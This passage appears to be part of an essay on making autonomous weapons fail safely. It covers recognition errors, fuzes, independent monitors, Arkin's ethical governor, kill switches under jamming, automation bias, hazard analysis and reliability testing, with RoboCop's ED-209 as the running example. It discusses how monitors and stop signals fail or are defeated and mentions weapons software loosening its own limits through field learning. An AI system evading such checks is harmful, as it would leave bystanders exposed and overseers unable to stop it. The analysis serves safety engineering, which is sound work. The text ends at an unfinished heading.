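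Some unfamiliar conditions are easy to detect. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure the light around it, so a cheap sensor could show when it is too dark for the detector. For less obvious cases, software can compare new pictures with its training pictures. This works best on strange scenes and is less useful when a new situation looks ordinary, such as a cleaner with a mop, or when an enemy has designed a disguise to look familiar.

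More varied training helps only partly. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their detectors on artificially darkened pictures. The retrained detectors found between 6 and 19 per cent of people in the simulated dusk, where they had previously found none. In the real night pictures, one retrained detector found 4 of the 759 people, up from 2.

Thermal sensors can help a machine find people in suitable conditions, but body heat does not show which side someone is on. Venkat and Anjali cite a rescue drone that combined thermal images taken along its path and found 38 of 42 people hidden under trees, with one false alert. It flew at walking pace about 35 metres above the ground and looked for people who stayed still.

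A system can also refer uncertain cases to a person. Its designers set two thresholds, and an operator decides about everyone who falls between them. With the "example" and "high" thresholds from the table, the weapon would attack about 15 fighters and one civilian by itself. It would refer about 23 people to the operator, of whom four or five would be fighters. An operator with a clear picture and enough time could save most of the civilians whom the weapon would have attacked at the lower threshold. Without a link to an operator, the weapon must hold fire in these cases, which is the same as using only the higher threshold.

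None of this catches a mistake that the system makes with well-founded confidence in familiar surroundings. Only safeguards outside the recognition software can stop the resulting shot.

### Sharkey's objection

Sharkey argues that robots cannot meet the legal duty to distinguish combatants from civilians, for three reasons. Their sensors can detect a human but reveal little else. Programmers have no definition of "civilian" that they can turn into code, since the law defines civilians only as people who are not combatants. And machines lack the common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what they detect. He suspects that human-level discrimination might not be computable at all, though he allows for limited success in narrow circumstances.

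His point about sensors is the most dated. Machines can now recognise uniforms and weapons in good pictures, but they still have trouble with distance, darkness and dust. The missing definition is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a weapon can treat everyone as a civilian until it has strong evidence to the contrary. For wars against fighters without uniforms, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* proposes holding fire until someone visibly takes part in the fighting, for example by aiming a weapon at friendly soldiers. Engineers could code something close to this, but the weapon would miss lookouts and bomb-layers.

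The point about common sense is the strongest of the three. A man aiming a rifle may be defending his family from looters, and a picture of him won't show this. General AI models reason about such situations far better than any system available in 2012, so it no longer seems safe to call the problem insoluble. But the largest models don't fit on a small drone's computer, and even a capable model can't reason from facts the drone's sensors didn't capture.

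Schmitt replies to the critics that an army can use undiscriminating weapons against military objects where there are no civilians. This reply doesn't depend on progress in AI. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* goes further and argues that a flawed drone may be lawful even in a city. In its example, a bomb would kill all five to ten civilians in an enemy headquarters, while a drone that mistakes mops for rifles would kill three to five. The paper argues that if the bomb would be lawful, the army must prefer the drone.

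The example works because it assumes that the commander knows the drone's error rate, knows roughly how many civilians are inside, and can count on the drone to stay in the building. The error rate is hard to know because performance drops outside test conditions. The comparison also favours the drone only if the bomb is the realistic alternative. If soldiers could enter the building, or the attack could wait until the cleaners had gone home, the drone might be the worse choice.

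Sharkey's conclusion therefore holds, for now, for weapons that search for people where civilians live, especially when the fighters wear no uniform, but not for weapons that attack missiles, warships or radars in places their users have good reason to think are free of civilians. This exception covers radars only if someone has checked where they are, since a radar could be on a school roof, as in Sharkey's example.

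The absence of civilians doesn't protect soldiers who surrender. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after launch at targets that someone is already watching, from those on a "long leash", which search for hours. The person who launches a tight-leash weapon can check for white flags first, but nobody has looked at the soldiers whom a long-leash weapon will find. If the weapon can't recognise surrender, those soldiers may have no way to give up.

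## Making a faulty weapon hold its fire

Recognition software will sometimes assign high confidence to a wrong identification. Whether that error kills anyone depends on the rest of the weapon. Engineers can add switches, timers, limits and even a second computer to keep the weapon from firing on a bad decision. All of these safeguards need a state the weapon can default to.

### When not firing is safe

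For a weapon, what engineers call the safe state usually means not firing. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) defines a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable level of risk, given what it is doing and where. By this definition, an armed weapon is unsafe in a warehouse but safe, except to the enemy, while it attacks a target.

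In the RoboCop boardroom, not firing is plainly safe, because Kinney threatens nobody and a robot that wrongly held its fire would only embarrass Jones. But on a ship under missile attack, a fault that stops the Phalanx gun from firing may get the crew killed. "When in doubt, don't shoot" is therefore a good rule for that gun in harbour and a bad one during an attack. The crew has to change the setting as the situation changes, and may make a mistake in doing so, as a Patriot crew did in 2003.

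An armed drone in the air can't just stop, because it would fall with its warhead on board. The guide suggests having it fly to a preset recovery point or crash in a preselected zone. A fallback can turn out badly, though. In one of the guide's examples, an unmanned boat's steering cable snapped and the boat went into its preset safe state, which was to spin in circles until it ran out of fuel. In another, a drone loses its radio link just after receiving an order to fire. The target may be gone by the time the link returns, so the guide would have the drone go back to its planned state instead of carrying out the old order. It also suggests that designers consider giving every command that affects safety an expiry time.

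Some weapons reach a point after which they have no safe state. A crew can sometimes steer a guided missile into empty ground, but it can't stop a shell after firing it.

### What fuzes can teach

A fuze is the part of a munition that sets off the warhead, and engineers have spent a century trying to keep it from doing so too early. Armies adopted most fuze safety rules after soldiers and civilians had died, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024), a presentation for the US Army. Fuzes in the First World War mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, but by the Second World War they needed two independent physical conditions before they would arm.

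The American standard, MIL-STD-1316, still follows this principle. It requires a fuze to have at least two safety features that respond to different conditions, at least one of which must arise only after the launch begins. In an artillery shell, one feature typically responds to the acceleration of firing and the other to the shell's spin. A shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but hardly spins, so it stays safe.

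The fuze arms only if every feature allows it to. If two features each fail once in 1,000 times, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. *MIL-STD-1316E*, a version of the standard, sets the same limit of one failure per million fuzes before the arming sequence starts. After launch, it allows one fuze in 1,000 to arm before reaching a safe distance from the launcher.

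Redington explains that fuze engineers, under guidance from the Army's review board, put the probability that software or microprocessor logic will fail at close to 100 per cent. They then don't have to analyse every way in which the program could go wrong. They place a simple gate behind it, which must also open before the warhead can explode, and show that this gate alone is reliable enough. For an autonomous weapon, the same approach would mean assuming that the recognition software will one day order a wrong attack, and asking what else would have to go wrong before the weapon fired.

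A drone's firing circuit could contain several switches in a row. One might close only if a separate position sensor shows the drone is inside its assigned area, and another only during mission hours. The US Department of Defense guide calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent firing by itself. For commands that affect safety, it also calls for two different messages in the right order. Such a circuit protects against stray currents, a switch stuck shut and random signals from a crashing computer. But if one computer operates both switches, a mistake in that computer can close both.

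The circuit does not protect the passengers of a bus that the drone mistakes for a troop carrier in the right area and at the right time, because the drone then has every permission it needs to fire. Fuzes have the same limitation. The failure rates in *MIL-STD-1316E* apply only until the munition reaches a safe distance or "friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection", so they protect the gun crew but not the people where the munition lands. Extending the method to protect civilians would require a physical condition that only lawful targets meet. A tank's steel disturbs the earth's magnetic field, which can help identify it, but a bulldozer's steel does the same. No physical quantity distinguishes a fighter from a civilian the way spin distinguishes a fired shell from a dropped one.

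### Watchdogs, monitors and the ethical governor

A watchdog timer is a counter that runs separately from the main program, which has to reset it at regular intervals, for instance ten times a second. If a reset doesn't arrive, the watchdog restarts the computer or cuts power to the guns. This catches programs that freeze or get stuck in a loop, but not a program that runs smoothly and makes bad decisions, which is probably what happened in the boardroom, where the countdown continued without interruption. A restart can also be dangerous if the computer comes back with the weapon armed, so the guide recommends that systems start up in a known safe state, with weapons disabled.

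An independent monitor checks the actions the main system proposes, as well as whether it is still running. The best-known design is Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple one that performs less well but that engineers understand thoroughly. A third part monitors the machine's condition. The complex controller stays in charge until the machine gets close to the limit of what the simple one could recover from, and then the simple one takes over.

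Engineers now call this approach run-time assurance, because the check happens while the machine is operating. A 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269-17, describes placing a safety monitor and one or more recovery functions around software that might learn or behave unpredictably. The US Department of Defense guide recommends similar "deterministic checkpoints", at which a person or a simple program reviews the planned action and can block it. It also recommends running these checks on a separate processor, so that a fault in the main software can't corrupt them.

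A simple monitor works very well for keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground, because it can calculate from height, speed and turning circle whether the aircraft can still pull up. A weapon's monitor can reliably check the weapon's location, where its barrel points and how many shots it has fired. But no one has a formula for determining whether a person is a civilian, so to check the target, the monitor would need its own recognition software and so could not stay simple.

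In 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed software that would check a robot's decisions to fire against the laws of war. He called it an "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. When the robot's other software generates a command to fire, the governor checks it against a list of written constraints. Some are prohibitions, such as a ban on firing at hospitals, and others are obligations, such as an order to attack a certain kind of target in a certain zone. The robot may fire only if the shot breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. The governor also estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that keep it proportionate. In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone held its fire while enemy fighters stood in a cemetery.

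The default is sensible because the robot does nothing unless it has a reason to shoot. Arkin also argued that a robot can wait until it is surer of its target because it has no life to lose. The governor could catch an unlawful order, or a target profile that ignores a protected site. But its rules apply to labels such as "fighter" and "hospital", which come from the recognition software. If that software labels mourners as fighters, the governor will apply its rules for fighters to them. A rule against shooting unarmed people would not have saved Kinney if the robot's data still showed a pistol in his hand.

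### Limits on area, time and number

Designers can also assume that some faults will get through and restrict what a faulty weapon can do. One way is to limit how long it operates. Suppose a drone meets 20 vehicles an hour and wrongly attacks one in 1,000. In two hours it meets 40, so the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 4 per cent. In 15 minutes it meets five, and the chance falls to 0.5 per cent. A limit on the number of attacks limits how often the drone can repeat a mistake, though its first attack is as likely to be wrong as before.

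Such limits have the great advantage of working even when nobody has detected the fault. They apply equally to a cracked lens, a bad target profile and a hacked computer, provided that the fault doesn't also affect whatever enforces them. For example, a false satellite signal can shift both the drone and its programmed boundary. A clock with its own battery is harder to disrupt, and a drone that carries two munitions can attack at most twice.

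The Geneva experts' December 2025 draft, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), which is not yet binding, would require limits on what types of targets a weapon can attack by itself, for how long, over what area and how many times. It would also keep the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human involvement, including through learning in the field, because the software could otherwise loosen its own limits.

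The draft would require states to ensure that a weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that nobody can deactivate would satisfy this provision if it were built to blow itself up at the end of its flight.

### The precedent of the mines

Self-destruction and self-deactivation are best known from mines, which remain dangerous long after the armies have left. A self-destructing mine explodes after a set time. A self-deactivating one becomes harmless when a part it needs, usually the battery, runs out. Deactivation is more dependable because nothing else has to work once the battery is dead. *MIL-STD-1316E* similarly requires the firing energy in electrically fired fuzes to drain away within 30 minutes of a fuze failure or of the end of the fuze's arming life.

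The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 treaty on mines, requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120. If 1,000 do remain, the back-up must deactivate at least 99 per cent of them.

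The treaty shows that states can agree on numerical limits for weapon failures, though they haven't set any for indiscriminate attacks. It also shows how slow this can be, since a state could put off complying for up to nine years. The limits cover only how long a mine stays dangerous, so a mine that works perfectly can still kill a child who steps on it during the first month.

A similar rule for autonomous weapons could limit the share that can still fire an hour after their mission should have ended. A numerical limit on recognition errors would be much harder to write, because those errors vary with the lighting, what people are wearing and how crowded the area is, whereas batteries run down in roughly the same way in most places.

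Self-destruction also suits some weapons better than others. A drone that explodes above a town may hurt the people it was supposed to spare, so under the US Department of Defense guide, the operator should get a warning first and the method should leave no unexploded munitions behind.

### Rebuilding ED-209

Suppose Omni Consumer Products gives ED-209 an independent monitor with its own camera, processor and power supply. The monitor checks only whether the suspect is holding a gun, and all it can do is block a shot.

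If the robot's recognition errs once in 1,000 encounters, it will wrongly target 100 people in 100,000 encounters with people who have dropped their guns. If the monitor misses one in 100 of these errors, it will prevent 99 of the shootings and one person will die, a combined rate of 1 in 100,000.

This result holds only if the two systems fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of the recognition errors come from something that blinds both systems, such as glare from the boardroom windows. The monitor then misses all ten of those errors, plus about one of the other 90. Eleven people die instead of one, and the combined rate is about 1 in 9,000. This is called a common-cause failure. Improving the monitor would hardly help, because ten people would still die even if it missed only one in 1,000 of the other errors. Halving the share of common errors would reduce the deaths from eleven to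 about six.

The company should therefore spend its money on making the two systems different. Two cameras of the same model are affected by the same glare, and two programs trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes. A thermal camera or a radar would help with glare. But if both systems follow a rule that treats a moving suspect as a threat, new sensors won't help Kinney, who is moving because his colleagues are pushing him about.

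In a bolder design, the monitor would use microphones to detect gunfire and block the robot's guns until someone had fired a shot. This would have saved Kinney, whatever was wrong with the robot's view of his hands. But the robot couldn't protect a hostage from a gunman who had not yet fired.

Every monitor also blocks some shots that it should allow. An error rate of one in 20 matters little for a police robot, but a ship's gun would fail to fire at one missile in 20. Designers who can't accept this sometimes use three sensors and follow any two that agree, so the system still works if one sensor is blind or gives a false alarm.

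Several cheaper measures would also have changed the scene.

| Safeguard | Would it have prevented the first shot? | Would it have ended the long burst? |
|---|---|---|
| A key for live ammunition, kept out of the boardroom | Yes | Yes |
| A watchdog timer | Only if the computer had frozen | Only if the computer had frozen |
| A monitor with its own camera | Probably, unless the crowd blocked both views | Yes, if it could recognise a man on the floor |
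| A mechanical limit of three rounds per burst | No | Yes |
| A hand switch that cuts power to the guns | Yes, if someone reached it within 20 seconds | Only after a delay |

The key is the crudest of these and the most reliable, because it doesn't depend on anyone understanding what is wrong with the robot.

### How much happens before a person can stop it

The number of shots fired before someone stops a malfunction is the firing rate times the delay times the number of weapons with the same fault. A Phalanx that fires 50 rounds a second fires 100 rounds if its supervisor takes two seconds to stop it. The accident at Lohatla was over before anyone could have reacted. If 30 drones share a fault and each attacks once a minute, a delay of five minutes allows 150 attacks.

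If each of the 30 drones carries only two munitions, they can make at most 60 attacks before they run out. Ammunition is one of the factors that Scharre says determine a weapon's "damage potential", the harm it can do before someone corrects it. The others are the danger of the task, the delay before correction, the speed of attack and the distance the weapon can cover. He adds up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at one time, since they probably share the same flaws.

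Stopping a faulty weapon takes longer than a person's reaction time, because someone has to notice that an attack was wrong, work out that the weapon is at fault, decide to stop it and send the order, and then the weapon has to respond. Scharre points out that operators may learn of a failure only after it has happened, so they can't necessarily prevent the first wrong attack. They can still prevent later ones. A weapon that waits for approval before each attack mostly avoids this problem, because it can carry out only one wrong attack per approval, however slow the person is.

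The order must also bypass whatever has failed. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that a software "kill switch" works only while the link holds and the weapon still responds to software commands. The technicians struggling with ED-209 may have been typing commands into the same program that had stopped responding. A switch that physically cuts power to the guns does not depend on that program. The US Department of Defense guide suggests that, on test ranges, designers consider letting more than one person order a ceasefire. For groups of drones, it calls for each drone to have its own abort, in case one does not respond to a group command.

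Stock exchanges halt trading automatically after a steep fall. According to Defense One, regulators introduced these "circuit breakers" after the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes in May 2010, as automated trading programs reacted to one another. The article proposes having people act as circuit breakers for weapons, but an automatic breaker would be faster. If a commander expects to find three tanks and the drones report a tenth attack, the whole group could pause until someone investigates. However, a pause is more dangerous for a unit under attack than for a stock exchange. An enemy who knew about the breaker might also set out cheap decoys to trip it.

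### Will the person disagree with the machine?

A supervisor who has enough time may still go along with the machine. Psychologists call excessive reliance on automation "automation bias" and unwarranted distrust of it "algorithm aversion". Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

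Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after receiving advice, more often when the task was hard and less often if they had done well in practice rounds. People who knew a moderate amount about AI relied on the AI most, while those who knew very little or a lot relied on it less. A short training course might therefore make a weapon's operators more trusting without making them more careful.

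Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the civilians 9 per cent. These figures understate the problem because in about half of those rounds the AI was right and couldn't mislead anyone. For the rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex and other differences, are about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the civilians.

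Both groups also appeared to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure probably greatly overstates their distrust. The number of rounds analysed nearly equals the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who answered correctly from the start and kept their answer.

The result for the cadets is encouraging. They also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was said to be, following its advice nearly twice as often when the description mentioned extensive testing. This can protect people only if the description is true. The difference may not come from military training, since the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets already knew more about AI.

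The experiment has more basic limitations as a test of whether people can stop a faulty weapon. Participants formed their own opinion before they received any advice, while a supervisor often sees the machine's label first. Kahn and colleagues could also measure only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they failed to act when the machine gave no warning. The second error matters more when a person has to stop a weapon, because a weapon that has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier won't raise an alarm.

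Better machines may make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more such errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A supervisor who has watched a weapon choose correctly 999 times is poorly prepared for an error on the thousandth. In the calculation for ED-209, the human monitor would then become less effective as the weapon's recognition improved.

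Each machine also gets less supervision as one person takes charge of more of them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the usual idea of human control assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. They propose that people command robots much as officers command subordinates, by setting the purpose, the rules and the acceptable risk, and then monitoring progress. This may be the only practical way to use hundreds of drones. But a good subordinate notices when the orders no longer fit the situation, and a malfunctioning drone fails to do this, so the limits that someone sets before launch have to prevent most of the harm that a human stop would otherwise prevent.

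### When the enemy jams the stop signal

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because the weapons can keep operating when enemies jam radio links. But jamming also blocks the order to stop, so nobody can call the weapon off in the conditions where autonomy is most attractive.

The designer has to decide what a drone does when it loses contact with its operators. If it holds its fire, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer, but if it carries on, the operators can't stop it when it malfunctions. The US Department of Defense guide leans towards caution. It calls for weapons to return to a safe state once an unexpected loss of contact has lasted for a set time, and to distinguish this from a planned loss, such as during a flight through a deep valley. However, an army that expects jamming could classify any loss of contact during the mission as planned.

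Engineers can make the stop signal much harder to jam than the rest of the link. Live video takes roughly a million bits a second, while a stop order might need only a hundred. If the transmitter spreads the stop order over the same band of frequencies at the same power, it can in principle withstand about 10,000 times as much jamming. The drone only has to receive the order, so it doesn't give away its position by transmitting. But without video, the operator can't see what the drone is about to attack. Operators could use the signal to announce a ceasefire or ground a fleet after the first report of a fault, but it would rarely save the first people in a drone's path.

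If a stop signal always gets through, an enemy who can forge it can stop every attack. Digital signatures largely prevent this. The owner signs each order with a secret key, and the drone carries only a public key that can check the signature, so capturing a drone doesn't reveal the secret key. A time stamp lets the drone reject a genuine order that the enemy recorded and sent again the next day. Stricter checks, though, make the drone more likely to reject a genuine order that arrives damaged.

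As a compromise, an operator might allow attacks for ten minutes at a time and renew the permission as long as all seems well. A faulty drone that loses its link can then do harm for ten minutes at most, but an enemy can disarm a working drone by jamming its link for up to ten minutes. A shorter period protects bystanders better but also makes the drone easier for an enemy to disarm.

The conflict hardly arises for a ship's gun, because the crew can cut its power by hand. It is most serious for a distant drone that only a radio signal can stop. An army that lets such a drone attack for an hour without contact has accepted that it may be unable to stop a faulty drone for that long, so that jamming won't disable a working one.

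## Testing for failures before deployment

If an army can't call off a drone for an hour, it needs to find the drone's faults before launch. Engineers start by working out on paper what could go wrong.

### Parts that can break

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) dates from 1949, when engineers first set it out as a procedure for weapons. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, describes how it works from the bottom up. Engineers list a system's parts, the ways each part can fail, and the causes and effects of each failure. An extended version also ranks failures by severity and probability. A few rows for ED-209 might look like this:

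| Part | How it fails | Cause | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that watches the suspect's hands | Picture freezes | Overheated processor | Robot acts on an old picture of a man with a gun | Catastrophic |
| Loudspeaker | No sound | Broken wire | Suspect never hears the order to drop the gun | Catastrophic |
| Switch in the firing circuit | Stuck closed | Welded contacts | Guns fire until they are empty | Catastrophic |
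| Knee joint | Seizes | Dirt | Robot can't chase anyone | Marginal |

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) may take as much work for a robot's knee as for its camera, although a stiff knee endangers nobody. A more serious weakness is that analysts using FMEA consider one failure at a time, while many accidents result from several failures together.

Fault tree analysis works backward from a possible accident. Bell Laboratories developed it in 1961 for the US Air Force's Minuteman nuclear missile, to find the combinations of failures that could cause disasters such as an accidental launch. Analysts write down the event they fear, ask what could cause it, and then ask what could lead to each of those causes. They join causes with "and" if all of them must occur together, and with "or" if any one is enough.

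In the boardroom, the feared event is ED-209 shooting an unarmed man. This can happen only if the guns hold live ammunition, something triggers them, and nobody cuts the power in time. The trigger could be a frozen camera, a coding mistake or a welded switch. Analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of conditions sufficient to cause the event. One combination is a frozen camera, live ammunition and nobody cutting the power in time. All of them include live ammunition, which is why locking it away is such a reliable safeguard.

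If engineers know how often each part fails, they can calculate the probability of the accident. They usually assume that the parts fail independently, but that assumption can be badly wrong. Thomas gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers treated two rubber seals in a booster as a main seal and a backup. In 1986, cold weather and mechanical pressure affected both seals, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew.

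A fault tree also contains only the causes that analysts thought of. Thomas found that a tree for an aircraft collision warning system omitted the possibility that the air traffic controller doesn't notice a displayed warning. Analysts often reduce software to a single box labelled "software failure", which doesn't help the programmers who have to make the software safe.

### Hazards with nothing broken

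*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a missile test in which every part worked. Navy aircraft were carrying missiles from one place to another, and a pilot followed instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead. Apparently nobody involved knew about the substitution feature.

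Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such hazards. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller gets back. They go through every command and ask when it would be unsafe. Finally, they ask why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a safe one might have no effect. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) suggests prompts for this last step, such as "Controller incorrectly believes X because".

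A command can be unsafe in four ways. For ED-209, the analysis might produce these rows:

| Problem with the command | Example | Possible reason, with nothing broken |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Robot doesn't cancel the count after the pistol falls | The rule for cancelling also requires the suspect to stand still |
| Given when dangerous | Robot fires at an unarmed man | The software assumes he has the gun until it detects an empty hand, and his colleagues block the view |
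| Too early, too late or out of order | Robot starts counting before it has finished giving the order | The timer and the voice run as separate programs |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Robot keeps firing after the man has fallen | Nobody wrote a rule for when to stop |

The last row gives a possible explanation for the long burst, which FMEA could attribute only to a broken part. The same analysis covers the technicians, whose order to stop was correct but had no effect.

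Leveson and Thomas report that in many comparisons STPA identified every accident scenario that older methods did, and more, at lower cost. Both are leading proponents of the method, so independent comparisons would be stronger evidence. STPA doesn't produce a failure rate. Thomas considers this a strength for software, because engineers who know about a mistake should fix it instead of estimating how often it will matter. That is good advice for a faulty countdown, but no one can remove every recognition error, so commanders still need a rate for those that remain.

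### From simulation to a hostile trial

Testers can turn the scenarios from a hazard analysis into a list of tests. Testing usually starts in simulation, where a computer can run thousands of encounters overnight and vary details such as whether a man drops his pistol after one second, ten seconds or nineteen. But a simulation includes only what its designers put into it. The ICRC notes that simulations generally can't replicate the real world even for simple tasks, and that checking a simulation's accuracy can become an endless task.

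Engineers then test the real hardware on a bench. They connect the robot's computer, sensors and firing circuit, put a meter in place of the guns, and feed in recorded or artificial signals. They can unplug a camera during a countdown to see whether the robot holds its fire.

In unarmed trials, the complete robot carries unloaded guns as it moves among people, and it records every shot it would have fired. Later, it fires live rounds at dummies on a range, with everyone well out of the way. These live-fire tests show whether recoil, smoke and heat disturb the sensors, and whether the guns stop when they should.

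In operational testing, typical users operate the weapon against people who try to fool it. For ED-209, the users would be ordinary police officers instead of company technicians. Some suspects would drop one gun and keep another, while others would be deaf, drunk or holding a telephone. The ICRC expects an enemy to try constantly to deceive a military weapon, so such a weapon needs harsher tests. In 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions.

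The stage that should have caught ED-209's fault depends on what the fault was. Simulation should have revealed a coding mistake in the countdown, and bench tests should have revealed a dead sensor. If the software couldn't recognise an empty hand, or treated a jostled man as a threat, the developers might not have noticed until the unarmed trials. They should have found any of these faults by then, provided that some trials took place in a crowded room. They might not have noticed the long burst until live-fire tests, when the robot would have kept shooting at a fallen dummy.

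The boardroom demonstration should have been an unarmed trial. With empty guns, the robot's log would still have recorded the order to fire, and the board would have learned just as much about the product. Live rounds could only have added information about how well the guns shoot, which can be tested without aiming at a person. Selecting a dummy round while live ones are on board isn't enough, as the Navy pilot's test shows.

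### How many clean trials?

If a weapon attacks the wrong person with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of *n* trials without a wrong attack is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually set this probability to 5 per cent and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record. The answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

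After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Claiming a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 trials without failing.

One failure doesn't rule out the claim, but it makes the test much longer. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) gives the numbers in the first two rows below for testing small bombs, and the same method produces the third.

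| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | about 63,000 |

Ten police robots could complete 30,000 unarmed trials in under two weeks if each met 30 actors an hour, eight hours a day. The same number of live trials with missiles that destroy themselves would use up more missiles than most armies own, so testers have to rely on simulations and on flying the seeker without a warhead.

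### Why very low rates are out of reach

Aircraft controls and similar systems must fail far less often than 1 time in 10,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years.

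They also considered two possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how fast a program improves, since developers normally correct each fault they find. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

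The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million inputs, independently of the others, two or more would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Those programs were not very reliable. With better ones, joint failures might be too rare to observe even in a century of testing but still too common to meet the reliability target. The same objection applies to any claim that a weapon and its monitor fail independently.

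Butler and Finelli's argument applies to extremely low failure rates. They call rates between one failure in 1,000 hours and one in 10 million moderate, and testing can confirm rates in part of that range. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest". *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written from Britain's defence laboratory, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. These positions are compatible. Ashmore worries that engineers who follow a standard without measuring reliability where they could may miss chances to reduce risk.

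The limits of testing matter more the longer a weapon will operate near people. For a missile that searches for a few minutes over open sea, testing may be able to show that the failure rate is low enough. A thousand ED-209s, the armed robots in RoboCop, would accumulate nearly 9 million hours if they patrolled all year. At one wrongful shooting per million hours, they would kill about nine people a year. To show that the rate was that low, the company would need 3 million hours of testing without a wrongful shooting, which would take 100 robots more than three years of running day and night.

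### What breaks the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the situations in which the weapon will operate. Suppose all 30,000 clean trials took place in daylight, but a tenth of real encounters happen at dusk, when the weapon errs once in 100 encounters. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper bound the rule gives. The error rate at dusk could be even higher, given how badly Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors did in simulated dusk. Testers can add dusk trials once they think of it, but the ICRC points out that nobody can test every combination of inputs, or even know what share of the possible outputs the tests have covered.

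The trials must also differ from one another. A program that handles one recorded scene correctly will usually handle it correctly 30,000 times in a row, so those runs count as only one trial.

In war, an enemy can deliberately cause failures that random trials would miss. A pattern of paint that fools the software might turn up by chance once in 10 million encounters, so no realistic number of random trials would reveal it, but an enemy who discovers it can paint it on every bus in a town. Testers playing the enemy can look for such patterns, but a failed search shows only that those testers didn't find one with the time and tools they had. The 3/*n* rule has no equivalent for trials chosen by an opponent.

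Trials have to start again after a software update, because the earlier failure-free trials tested the old version. A test site that runs 200 trials a day needs 150 days to complete 30,000, so if the developers update the software every month, no version will reach that number. A small correction to a map may leave most of the old evidence valid, but someone has to show that it does. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any picture, including those it used to get right. According to the ICRC, developers of civilian systems usually stop the learning before release, because systems that keep learning in use make more errors. A weapon that learned in the field would change slightly each time, so it would be running software that nobody had tested.

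### The M85 bomblet

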